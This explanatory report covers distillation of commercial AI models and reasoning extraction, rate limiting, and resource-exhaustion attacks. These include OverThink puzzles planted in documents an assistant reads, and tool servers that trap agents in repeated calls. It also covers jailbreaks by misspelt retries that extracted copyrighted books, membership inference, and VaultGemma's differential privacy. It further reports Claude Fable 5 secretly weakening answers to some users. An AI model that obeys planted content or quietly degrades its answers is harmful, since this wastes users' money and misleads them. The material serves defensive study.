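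OpenAI applies a similar rule to the proxies themselves. Since November 20, businesses have needed its approval to give third parties direct access to its models, 日本時事新聞 reports. Apps that only use a model for one of their features don't need approval. The rule will not stop transfer stations that already operate in secret, but resellers can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

The law adds little protection beyond these private rules. Microsoft could sue Storm-2139 because its members had used stolen keys. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that patents protect poorly against distillation, since a copier does not need to use a patented method. Trade-secret law covers only information that is kept secret, and anyone who prompts a model can see its ordinary outputs.

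### Giving less away in each reply

If a provider cannot limit how many replies a copier collects, it can limit how much each reply reveals. OpenAI and Google did this in response to an earlier, much smaller attack. In that attack, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to a mathematical symmetry that does not affect the output, for less than $20 in fees.

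The final layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's Ada model has a list of 1,024 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the scores cannot all vary independently. Anyone who collects the scores for enough prompts can count the independent patterns in them, which gives the length of the internal list, and can then work out the layer. OpenAI's API reported probabilities for only the few likeliest tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to any token. Researchers used the bonus to push each token to the top in turn and read off its score. They also found the length of the list for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to restrict how customers could combine bonuses with reported probabilities.

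Unlike the researchers, who got exact parameters but nothing they could use as a chatbot, the copiers of 2026 had only Claude's replies, which they could train on. The most useful thing for copiers to obtain is the model's reasoning, which it writes out before it answers. OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning and keeps the full version encrypted.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes how the July campaign obtained the full reasoning without breaking the encryption. A developer's program can receive the reasoning in encrypted form. The operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and got a model to write it out as readable text.

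According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI tested how much more a model learns from another model's full reasoning than from summaries of it. It trained two copies of one model on programming and security work by a far stronger model, one with the full reasoning and the other with the summaries. Both then had a short course of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When both could think at great length, the copy trained on the full reasoning scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws, and the other scored 26.2%. When both could think only briefly, the copy trained on the full reasoning scored 13.6% and the other 18.0%. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to hold back a copier who can run the model for a long time, but it would not prevent him from learning from the summaries and answers.

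OpenAI has since added several protections. It trains its models on attacks that have succeeded, a form of adversarial training, so that they refuse to reveal their reasoning but still answer ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate filters inspect the model's inputs and outputs, including anything it passes to other software. GPT-6.2 also ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if somebody has changed an earlier message.

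In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses extracted the reasoning from an earlier request in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If the 16,000 requests of July 24 and 25 had succeeded at the first rate, the operators would have obtained about 8,600 pieces of reasoning, compared with 32 at the second. The real requests may not have resembled the tests, and it is unclear which change mattered because OpenAI changed the model and the protections together. The result is still stronger than most because the attackers were adaptive. Throttling also becomes more useful at a success rate of 0.2%, because a copier needs 500 attempts on average for each success.

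Developers bear much of the burden. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming the output of other software. With the newest models, OpenAI then discards the reasoning that came after the change, so the model has to think again. The developer waits longer and pays more, and the answer may be worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, or to shorten it with OpenAI's own tool.

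Anthropic introduced filters against reasoning extraction in October. It says they reduced the amount attackers could extract through its own platform by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and that they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. For a service with 10 million requests a day, that could still mean thousands of mistakes daily, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests. OpenAI did not include a false alarm rate with its own results, so outsiders cannot compare how often the two systems block legitimate requests.

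Differential privacy does little to prevent this copying, because copiers want the model's general skills, which don't depend on any one training record. A textbook from eCampusOntario, adapted from NIST's taxonomy of attacks, describes differential privacy's protection against model extraction as "limited".

### Altered answers

The US agencies also recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers, so that the copies turn out worse. A copier who does not notice will not open new accounts, and will instead pay for bad data and train on it.

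The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. A banned customer can appeal or switch providers, but one who receives subtly altered answers might put faulty code into a product or rely on a wrong calculation. The agencies suggest that providers inform legitimate researchers, but a provider that could reliably tell who was legitimate would have little need to alter answers in secret.

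Anthropic had tried and abandoned a similar approach three months before the agencies recommended secrecy. Claude Fable 5, released in June, had hidden safeguards that weakened its responses to some requests. Within two days, after an outcry, the company said it would tell users when this happened (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). According to WinBuzzer (2026), Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and would now openly send suspected distillation requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

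Secrecy may also be least effective against the copiers who matter most. The agencies themselves say that the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems to evaluate the quality of what they collect and to detect countermeasures. A laboratory can send the same question through several accounts and compare the replies, which a student with only one account cannot do.

### How much the copying explains

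China's Ministry of Commerce said on September 9 that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The Next Web quotes an embassy spokesman who called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, and reports that none of the six companies replied to requests for comment. The ministry is right about the technique, as Anthropic and the agencies also say, but this point does not answer the complaint about false accounts.

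The public evidence does not yet fully support the accusations. OpenAI linked the core of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence. The American companies also have an interest in the matter. Anthropic, for example, uses its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It argues that Chinese progress owes much to copying and so does not show that the controls have failed.

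The agencies make the strongest claim, describing distillation as the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. CNAS also considers it a serious threat, but explains that nobody can measure its effect directly. An analyst would have to train a Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, and has access to neither the model nor the data. The training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on coding tests than on abstract puzzles, which is consistent with copying, since coding skill may be easier to extract, but equally consistent with companies putting their limited resources into skills they can sell.

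CNAS's strongest indirect evidence is the volume of copied data. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on 6.4 billion tokens. A third of the copied total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times as much, rather than the orders of magnitude more that CNAS claims. DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges. If they were of average length, it obtained 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens from Claude, less than R1's fine-tuning data. The volume is therefore better evidence that copying mattered to MiniMax than that it mattered to DeepSeek, although the figures cover only what Anthropic detected.

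The agencies' advisory also has some odd details. It says that DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. Two of the models it lists, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain why they are listed, but not the stated dates. The advisory also says that Moonshot copied gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and run. Moonshot could have collected any amount of its output on its own computers, without an account.

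## Overload at ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Throttling did little against copiers who could spread their requests over thousands of accounts. An older use of throttling is to keep a service running when more requests arrive than its servers can handle. ChatGPT and DeepSeek have both had that problem, and in both cases it is hard to tell how much of the traffic was hostile.

### Two overloads

On November 8, 2023, ChatGPT went down shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern Time for about 90 minutes, according to *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*. The trouble returned that afternoon. OpenAI's public incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), starts at 12:03 p.m. Pacific Time and reports a fix 38 minutes later, but the outages continued. That evening OpenAI attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". A DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack floods a server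 with requests from many machines at once, so blocking any one of them makes little difference. OpenAI declared the incident over at 1:21 p.m. the next day, just over 25 hours after the log's first entry.

The outages affected both the chatbot and the API, so they also affected other companies' products that ran on OpenAI's models. ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users at the time, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT and APIs affected by ‘periodic outages’ after DDoS attack* (2023) reported that some of them had problems. Kelly's *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack*, for CNN, reported that users who could not get in saw a message that the platform was at capacity.

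OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at first blamed the outages on enthusiasm for features the company had announced that week. He may have been partly right. According to The Stack, when ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's engineers mistook its popularity for a DDoS attack. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for the November outages, but such a claim is not proof. The incident shows how long recovery took, but OpenAI's log does not describe how the company restored service, so it is unclear whether throttling helped.

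DeepSeek was more open about what it limited. On January 27, 2025, while its app topped Apple's download chart, the company reported "large-scale malicious attacks" and restricted new registrations. The Digital Insider's *DeepSeek restricts sign-ups amid ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* quotes a notice that only people with a mainland Chinese phone number could register. The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* reports that existing users could still log in, although performance had suffered.

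About a week later, registration was open again and the login page no longer showed the warning. *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns*, from the software company Jitterbit, quotes the company's Bill Conner, who thought the restriction's real purpose was to avoid scrutiny from foreign regulators. DeepSeek published no traffic figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the restriction worked, the attackers gave up or DeepSeek added servers.

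### How a rate limit works

Many services limit requests with a method called the token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket of permits, and each request uses one. The bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full, and the server rejects any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. Engineers call these permits tokens, but they are unrelated to login tokens or to the fragments of words that a language model reads.

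Suppose a bucket holds 20 permits and refills at 10 a minute. A customer with a full bucket can send 20 requests at once, and then one every six seconds. They can send at most 30 requests in any one minute and 620 in any one hour. Allowing bursts matters because people do not work at an even pace. A programmer may send nothing for ten minutes and then five requests in a few seconds, and a strict rule of one request every six seconds would delay her even though her average is low.

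This rule limits the requests from each account but not the total. A thousand accounts can together send 20,000 requests at once and then 10,000 a minute. If the servers can handle only 5,000 a minute, they will fall behind even though no account has exceeded its limit. Operators therefore also set a limit for the whole service. But suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 requests come from an attacker. If the service accepts half of all requests at random, it will also reject about half of the 1,000 legitimate ones.

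The service can put excess requests in a queue instead of rejecting them. This works well for a burst that lasts a few seconds. In a longer overload, the queue in this example would grow by 5,000 requests a minute. After ten minutes it would hold 50,000, and a new request would wait another ten minutes. By then the sender has probably given up or tried again, so the servers are producing answers nobody is waiting for. It is better to keep the queue short and reject any further requests immediately.

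An operator can also choose which requests to reject first, a method called load shedding. A provider might pause jobs that can wait until night, then turn away free accounts, and keep paying customers connected for as long as possible. DeepSeek similarly restricted new users to keep the service running for existing ones. Of all these methods, load shedding comes closest to the graceful degradation in NIST's definition of resilience.

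A server has to receive a request and look up the sender before it can reject it. A large enough flood of requests can overwhelm that step, so operators also filter traffic before it reaches the machines that check accounts.

### Counting computation

A limit on requests protects an ordinary website fairly well because its pages all cost about the same to deliver. Requests to a language model vary far more in cost. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) lists the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro as $270 per million output tokens. At that price, a reply of 100 tokens costs less than three cents and 100,000 tokens of reasoning and text cost $27, but each request would use one permit from the bucket.

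The obvious remedy is to fill the bucket with units of computation, usually the model's own tokens, but the length of a reply is unknown until the model has finished it. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) handles this for AI agents by reserving the most tokens a request could use and returning the unused ones afterwards. If a prompt has 2,000 tokens and the reply may have up to 8,000, the server reserves 10,000. If the reply has only 1,000, the server returns 7,000. A customer who sets a high maximum may therefore reach the limit sooner than their actual usage would justify.

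### Inputs that make a model work harder

An attacker can exploit these differences in computation. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) were the first to do this systematically, in *Sponge Examples*. They noticed that two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. A language model splits a familiar word into a few long pieces and an unfamiliar one into many short ones, so a single typing error in a 16-letter word could raise the number of pieces from four to seven. More pieces require more computation, and strange input can also cause a very long output.

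The researchers searched for the worst inputs by timing the model on a pool of random texts, making new texts from the slowest and repeating the process. The resulting texts often made language models use about 30 times as much time and energy. The energy used by image classifiers rose by only 1% to 3%, because they convert every picture to the same size and do about the same amount of computation on each. The researchers also tried the method on Microsoft's Azure translation service, using texts of only 50 characters. The response time rose from one millisecond to as much as six seconds, partly because the service returned translations thousands of characters long.

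The researchers assumed that their attack would face no rate limit. Their experiments used about 200,000 queries, which would take one account two weeks at 10 a minute. A rate limit would slow the search for bad inputs, but an attacker who had found one could send it without exceeding the limit. He could also search on his own copy of a different model, because inputs found on one translation model still raised the time or energy used by others by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3. As a defence, the researchers propose calculating the most time or energy an input should need and stopping processing when it exceeds that.

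Attackers can make reasoning models do extra work. In the OverThink attack, the attacker plants a laborious but harmless puzzle in a web page or document that an assistant will read. The assistant solves the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question normally. Kumar and colleagues tested nine models on questions with such documents attached. In the worst case, OpenAI's o1 went from about 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440, or 46 times as many, and still answered every question correctly. In coding agents, reasoning rose by as much as 12.7-fold in OpenCode, 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8-fold in Claude Code, and all the finished programs passed their tests.

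The defences either missed the attack or reduced accuracy. Three commercial or open-source filters for malicious prompts flagged nothing, since the puzzle contains nothing forbidden. Having a second model remove irrelevant text eliminated the extra reasoning when the attacker had written the puzzle to fit the document. But accuracy on the test problems fell from the usual 60% to 30%, because the second model also removed useful information. Paraphrasing the document reduced the extra reasoning to 1.5 times the normal amount, with accuracy at 40%.

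Kumar and colleagues also conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, because Claude Fable 5 used 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens under attack as Claude 3.7. This is weak evidence, since a newer model may also use more tokens when it isn't under attack.

OverThink is particularly hard to throttle because the request comes from an innocent user. The attacker needs no account and sends nothing to the model, so the provider has no attacker requests to limit. If the provider limits each user's computation, the extra reasoning counts against the victim's allowance. Without such a limit, the provider bears the cost when the victim pays a flat fee.

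### Agents that keep calling a tool

Capping the length of each reply limits the damage one question can do, but an agent produces many replies for one task. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Beyond Max Tokens* by altering tool servers, the programs that an agent calls to look something up or carry out an action. The altered server delayed the real result and led the agent to call it repeatedly, writing a long message each time. It eventually returned the correct result, so the user still got a proper answer.

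Each reply was limited to 16,384 tokens, but that did not limit the number of replies. Across six models and two sets of tasks, the output per question grew 65 to 658 times longer, in the worst case from 87 tokens to 57,255. When the researchers ran ordinary requests on the same machine during the attack, it processed them at about half the usual speed because the long conversations filled the memory of its graphics chips. The test directly measured one customer's task slowing down another's, although it used a simulated agent on a single machine with eight chips.

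Monitors for suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Limits on tokens or tool calls per session kept the cost down, but the agent could still waste whatever they allowed. Zhou and colleagues count this as a failure to stop the attack, but an operator might accept it, since throttling is meant to limit the bill, not to catch the attacker. The main weakness is that the limit has to leave room for the longest legitimate task. If that task needs 60,000 tokens, an attacker can make a question that normally takes 260 tokens use about 230 times as many.

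Input can become even more expensive than output. At each step, an agent usually sends the model everything that has happened so far, and the provider charges for all of it again. Suppose the original instructions have 1,000 tokens and each tool result adds 5,000. The first call sends 1,000 tokens of input and the twentieth sends 96,000, for a total of 970,000 over the 20 calls. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total.

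Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, tested attacks that exploit this growth by returning inflated tool results. In the most extreme of 243 runs, the total input was 14,293 times that of the first call. Because a first call can be very short, this ratio makes the attacks sound more expensive than they were. The most expensive one cost $3.40, but that is still about 136 times the maximum for an ordinary session (2.5 cents), and an agent may run thousands of sessions a day.

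The researchers then set limits on prompt size, prompt growth, repeated calls and total spending in the software that runs the agent. Under three different settings, these limits stopped all 41 attacks replayed from recordings, though recorded attacks cannot adapt to a defence. In a separate live test, the limits blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 ordinary four-step tasks finish. Few developers seem to use similar safeguards. In a random sample of 95 public code repositories for connecting agents to tools, only 17 had any, and only one limited spending.

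### Budgets that let an agent recover

A spending limit can also end a legitimate task halfway through, which may be what the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by dividing each task into parts, giving each part a token budget based on records of normal runs, and holding back a reserve. If an agent exhausted its budget or got stuck, the software stopped it, checked which parts were really complete and used the reserve to resume from there. Nothing could refill the reserve, so an attacker could not restart the task indefinitely.

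The table shows their results with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash model, which used about 179,000 tokens per task when not under attack. The token counts are for the strongest version of each attack, and the completion rates are averages over all versions.

| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Tasks completed with budgets and a reserve | Tasks completed with budgets alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
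| Padding added to several tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 58% | 21% |
| One enormous tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 64% | 23% |
| False error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 55% | 31% |

The budgets saved 77% of the tokens in the second attack but only 5% in the third, which had not used many extra tokens to begin with. The reserve made a larger difference to users, since without it the agent completed fewer than a third of its tasks. With no attack, the model completed 76% of tasks with or without the whole system. Under the strongest padding attack, the defence saved tokens but lowered the completion rate from 57% to 43%. The system also needs a trusted program that can check the agent's progress, for example by looking up whether an order exists, but many open-ended tasks have no such check.

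These experiments measure what an attack requires and how well a budget limits it, mostly on standard test tasks. Few controlled studies measure throttling on AI services with real customers. Engineers have written a lot about rate limits, and companies report outages, but they rarely publish how many hostile and legitimate requests a limit blocked.

### What usage limits cost customers

The most visible limits on AI services apply to ordinary paying customers, not attackers. On August 28, 2025, Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, mainly because of heavy use of its programming tool, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*, one limit covered all models and another covered Claude Opus 4, both in addition to an existing limit that reset every five hours. Anthropic also cited account sharing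 and cost. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said that some customers ran Claude Code around the clock and that one had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

Anthropic estimated that the weekly limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. According to VentureBeat, developers objected that the company was punishing many people for the behaviour of a few, and businesses with long-running projects were likely to reach the limits soonest. Complaints had begun before the announcement. Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* describes subscribers on the $200 plan who lost access without explanation after a few requests.

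Anthropic has since both raised and lowered its limits. *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* announced a temporary 50% increase from May 13, 2026, which the company extended several times. On August 29, Anthropic said it would permanently raise the standard limit by 25% from September 14. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) points out that this also cut current users' limits by 17%, from 150% of the old standard to 125%. Anthropic mentioned the reduction in the same thread, but far more people saw the post about the increase.

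In the same month, OpenAI brought back a five-hour limit for ChatGPT Plus subscribers that it had removed earlier in the summer. *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a collection of complaints from the anonymous blog The AI Downside, found that users objected less to limits than to being unable to predict them. The collection cannot show how common the problem was, but the complaint is reasonable, because customers can plan around a small allowance more easily than around one that changes every few weeks.

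Rate limits can also block people who have sent few requests. If a service counts requests by network address because visitors have no accounts, everyone on a university's network may share one allowance. If 500 students shared 10 requests a minute equally, each could send one every 50 minutes, and one student's faulty script could use up the allowance for everyone.

For agents, the timing of a limit matters as much as its size. A person who reaches a limit in a conversation can continue later with little loss, but an agent that stops at step 35 of 40 may leave a program half rewritten after spending most of the money. Shortening the agent's history makes the allowance last longer, but deleting old results can keep the agent from finishing its task. Zhang and colleagues gave agents 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, using models from two providers. The agents completed 10 tasks with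 one provider and 11 with the other when the software condensed the history, but only two with each when it deleted the old results.

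## VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters, in September 2025. Limits on requests cannot protect it, because anyone can download it. Google trained it from the start with differential privacy, so that no single passage of training text could affect it much. It was then the largest open language model trained entirely this way, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. In June 2026, one of its developers, Amer Sinha, still cited it in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026) as proof that differential privacy works at production scale.

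### What ordinary language models reveal

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. If a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model may predict every token correctly and so reproduce the passage. Researchers call this memorisation, and they usually test for it by giving a model 50 tokens from its training data and checking whether it continues with the next 50.

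Companies train their chatbots to refuse such requests and add filters, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a novel, told them to continue it exactly, and kept asking for more if that succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once and produced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly misspelt versions of the instruction until one worked. Claude needed 258 attempts and then produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 and stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. The researchers tried 11 copyrighted books, and most experiments produced 10% of the text or less.

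A famous novel appears in training data many times, whereas a patient's file might appear once, so books are a poor guide to how easily private records leak. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested more ordinary text. They counted a passage as extractable if the model would produce it at least once in a thousand attempts. With the open model OLMo 2 32B, they could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages word for word and 2.57% if they allowed small differences. The usual test, which checks only a model's most likely continuation, can miss text that repeated attempts would reveal. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the most likely continuation from the model Llama 1 13B differed slightly from the book, but the model would produce the exact words about one time in seven.

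Membership inference reveals less than extraction, because the attacker learns only whether a record was in the training data. Researchers often score these attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack rates a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters, on different subsets of the same data to compare how well models predict a text with and without having trained on it. The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 in ordinary training. It rose when a model trained on the same data more than once, for example from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model made two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it.

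*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 membership inference attacks on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. Many earlier tests had compared old training texts with newer texts from outside the training data, so an attack could succeed just by recognising the date. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups by wording and, where they could, by date and quality. Some data remained easier to detect, particularly curated maths problems. Membership inference on large language models is therefore fairly weak on average, but the average is a poor guide to the risk for the most exposed records or from better attacks in future.

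### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee about any two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. Training involves chance, so each dataset can lead to many different models, some more probable than others. The guarantee requires these probabilities to be similar for the two datasets. In the standard definition, which McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, also use, training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible outcomes:

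Pr[training on D gives an outcome in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives an outcome in O] + δ

Here e is about 2.718. If ε and δ were both zero, the two probabilities would have to be equal, and the model could learn nothing from any record. At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so one record can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Developers must keep δ tiny, because a procedure that published each record with probability δ would still satisfy the definition.

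The inequality covers every possible outcome, so it covers anything an attacker works out from the finished model. It holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset.

### How well an attacker can do

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose an attacker examines a model and says whether Anna's medical file was in the training data. Let O be the set of models for which he would say yes. If Anna's file was in the data, the probability that he says yes is his true positive rate. If it was not, the probability is his false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives:

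true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At ε = 2 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker can find at most 7.39 × 0.1%, or about 0.74%, of true members. VaultGemma's δ is too small to change this. If the attacker checked a list of a million people, 1,000 of whom were in the data, he would correctly identify at most about seven of those 1,000 and wrongly name about 1,000 others.

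The limit is much looser for an attacker who accepts more false positives. At a false positive rate of 10%, he could find up to 74% of members. Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives a second inequality, and together the two cap the AUC at e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.88 at ε = 2. The attacks described above reached only about 0.7 on models with no such protection, so a budget of 2 still allows attacks that perform as well on average as today's. It mainly protects against confident identification of individual records, including unusual ones, and this protection will still apply when attacks improve.

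Larger budgets soon make the limit useless. NIST gives ε = 19.61 for the 2020 US Census, and e^19.61 is about 328 million. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the formula allows a true positive rate far above 100%. It would restrict only an attacker who made less than one false accusation per 328 million people, roughly the US population. The noise in the census may still have protected people, since the formula describes the worst case. McKenna and colleagues note that budgets even above 1,000 have been effective against attempts to reconstruct training data.

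The next census may not use differential privacy, because on June 4, 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to its statistics. The order, which Desfontaines reproduces in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, instructs the bureau to publish less detailed figures instead and to withhold figures only as a last resort. Dwork (2026), one of the inventors of differential privacy, argues in *An American privacy emergency* that less detail does not guarantee confidentiality. In her example, if the bureau publishes only the combined number of employees at a town's one brewery and one bottling company, anyone who knows the brewery's number can subtract it to find the bottler's.

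### How to train a model privately

Developers train a neural network by repeatedly calculating gradients. The gradient for one example is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that shows how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error on that example. In ordinary training, the developer averages the gradients of a batch of examples and adjusts the parameters accordingly. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so a large influence. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits this influence and hides what remains of it:

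1. Choose a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient by shortening it to a fixed maximum length if it is longer. With a maximum of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Average the clipped gradients and add a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each entry.
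5. Update the parameters with the result.
6. Add the privacy cost of this update to the total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

Clipping limits how much any example can change an update, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Choosing batches at random also helps, because an attacker cannot tell which updates used a particular record. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total privacy loss from the amount of noise, the batch size, the size of the dataset and the number of updates. Developers usually choose ε first and use the accountant to find how much noise they need.

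### VaultGemma's guarantee and test results

The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where the protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. The training data consisted of about 13 trillion tokens from web pages, code and scientific articles. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence does not correspond to a document or a person.

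To test for memorisation, Google took about a million passages from the training data, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of the passages, even when Google counted output that differed by up to 10% as a match. All the earlier Gemma models in the comparison reproduced some passages.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that VaultGemma, Google's Gemma 3 1B and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 gave on five standard tests. Only VaultGemma was trained with differential privacy.

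| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Choosing the end of a passage (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easier school science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

VaultGemma fell furthest behind Gemma 3 on trivia, which depends on remembering particular facts. On harder science questions, most of which have four possible answers, it scored 26.5%, barely more than guessing. Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), describes the model as about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Privacy does not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design. A fairer comparison would use a second VaultGemma trained without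 clipping or noise.

The download page for Google's *vaultgemma-1b* suggests using the model for privacy research or as a base for further training on sensitive data, such as medical or financial records. The model isn't a finished chatbot, and it accepts only 1,024 tokens of input, far too few for most agents.

### Text that appears more than once

Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. A useful model has to learn repeated facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. But private information can also be repeated. A home address might appear on a dozen websites, and hundreds of one person's posts might end up in the training data.

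The guarantee weakens quickly with each repetition. Under the standard rule for groups of records, a budget of 2 for one sequence becomes 4 for two, 6 for three, and so on. The table applies the limit on membership inference to repeated text, again at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Sequences containing the information | Combined ε | Largest share of members an attacker could find |
|---|---|---|
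| 1 | 2 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | Almost 100% |

Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and the privacy guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a document included seven times, the formal limit is almost useless.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models. VaultGemma continued 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, its rate rose to 9.8%. In one case it produced the second half of a hash, a string of seemingly random characters that a model cannot guess from general knowledge.

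These results are consistent with Google's. A random sample consists mostly of passages that appear once, which models rarely memorise, while Diwan and colleagues deliberately chose passages that models are likely to memorise. Google's test is therefore a good guide to the risk for a typical passage, but not for the passages most at risk. VaultGemma's lower rate compared with the other models suggests that private training helped even with repeated text. It is hard to tell how much it helped, because Gemma 2 2B is twice as large as VaultGemma and Llama was trained on different data.

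Diwan and colleagues also asked for contact details of people with common first names. Two of 200 answers matched real people, though the researchers could not confirm that these details came from the training data.

Removing duplicates before training would reduce this problem. When developers know who wrote each text, they can also protect all of a person's texts together, as Sinha and McKenna recommend. Developers usually cannot tell which pages from the open web concern the same person.

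### Why privacy needs large batches and small models

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to each update regardless of batch size, so the noise is smaller relative to the summed gradient when the batch is larger. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences. The noise in each parameter's summed gradient had a standard deviation of 0.61, where 1 is the maximum length of one clipped gradient. Across the model's billion parameters, the noise vector was about 19,400 long. If all 518,000 gradients had the maximum length and pointed the same way, their sum would be 518,000 long and the noise would be less than 4% of it. With a batch of 1,000, the same noise would be at least 19 times as long as the sum. A smaller batch would need somewhat less noise, because each record would take part in fewer updates, but this reduction would not offset the smaller sum.

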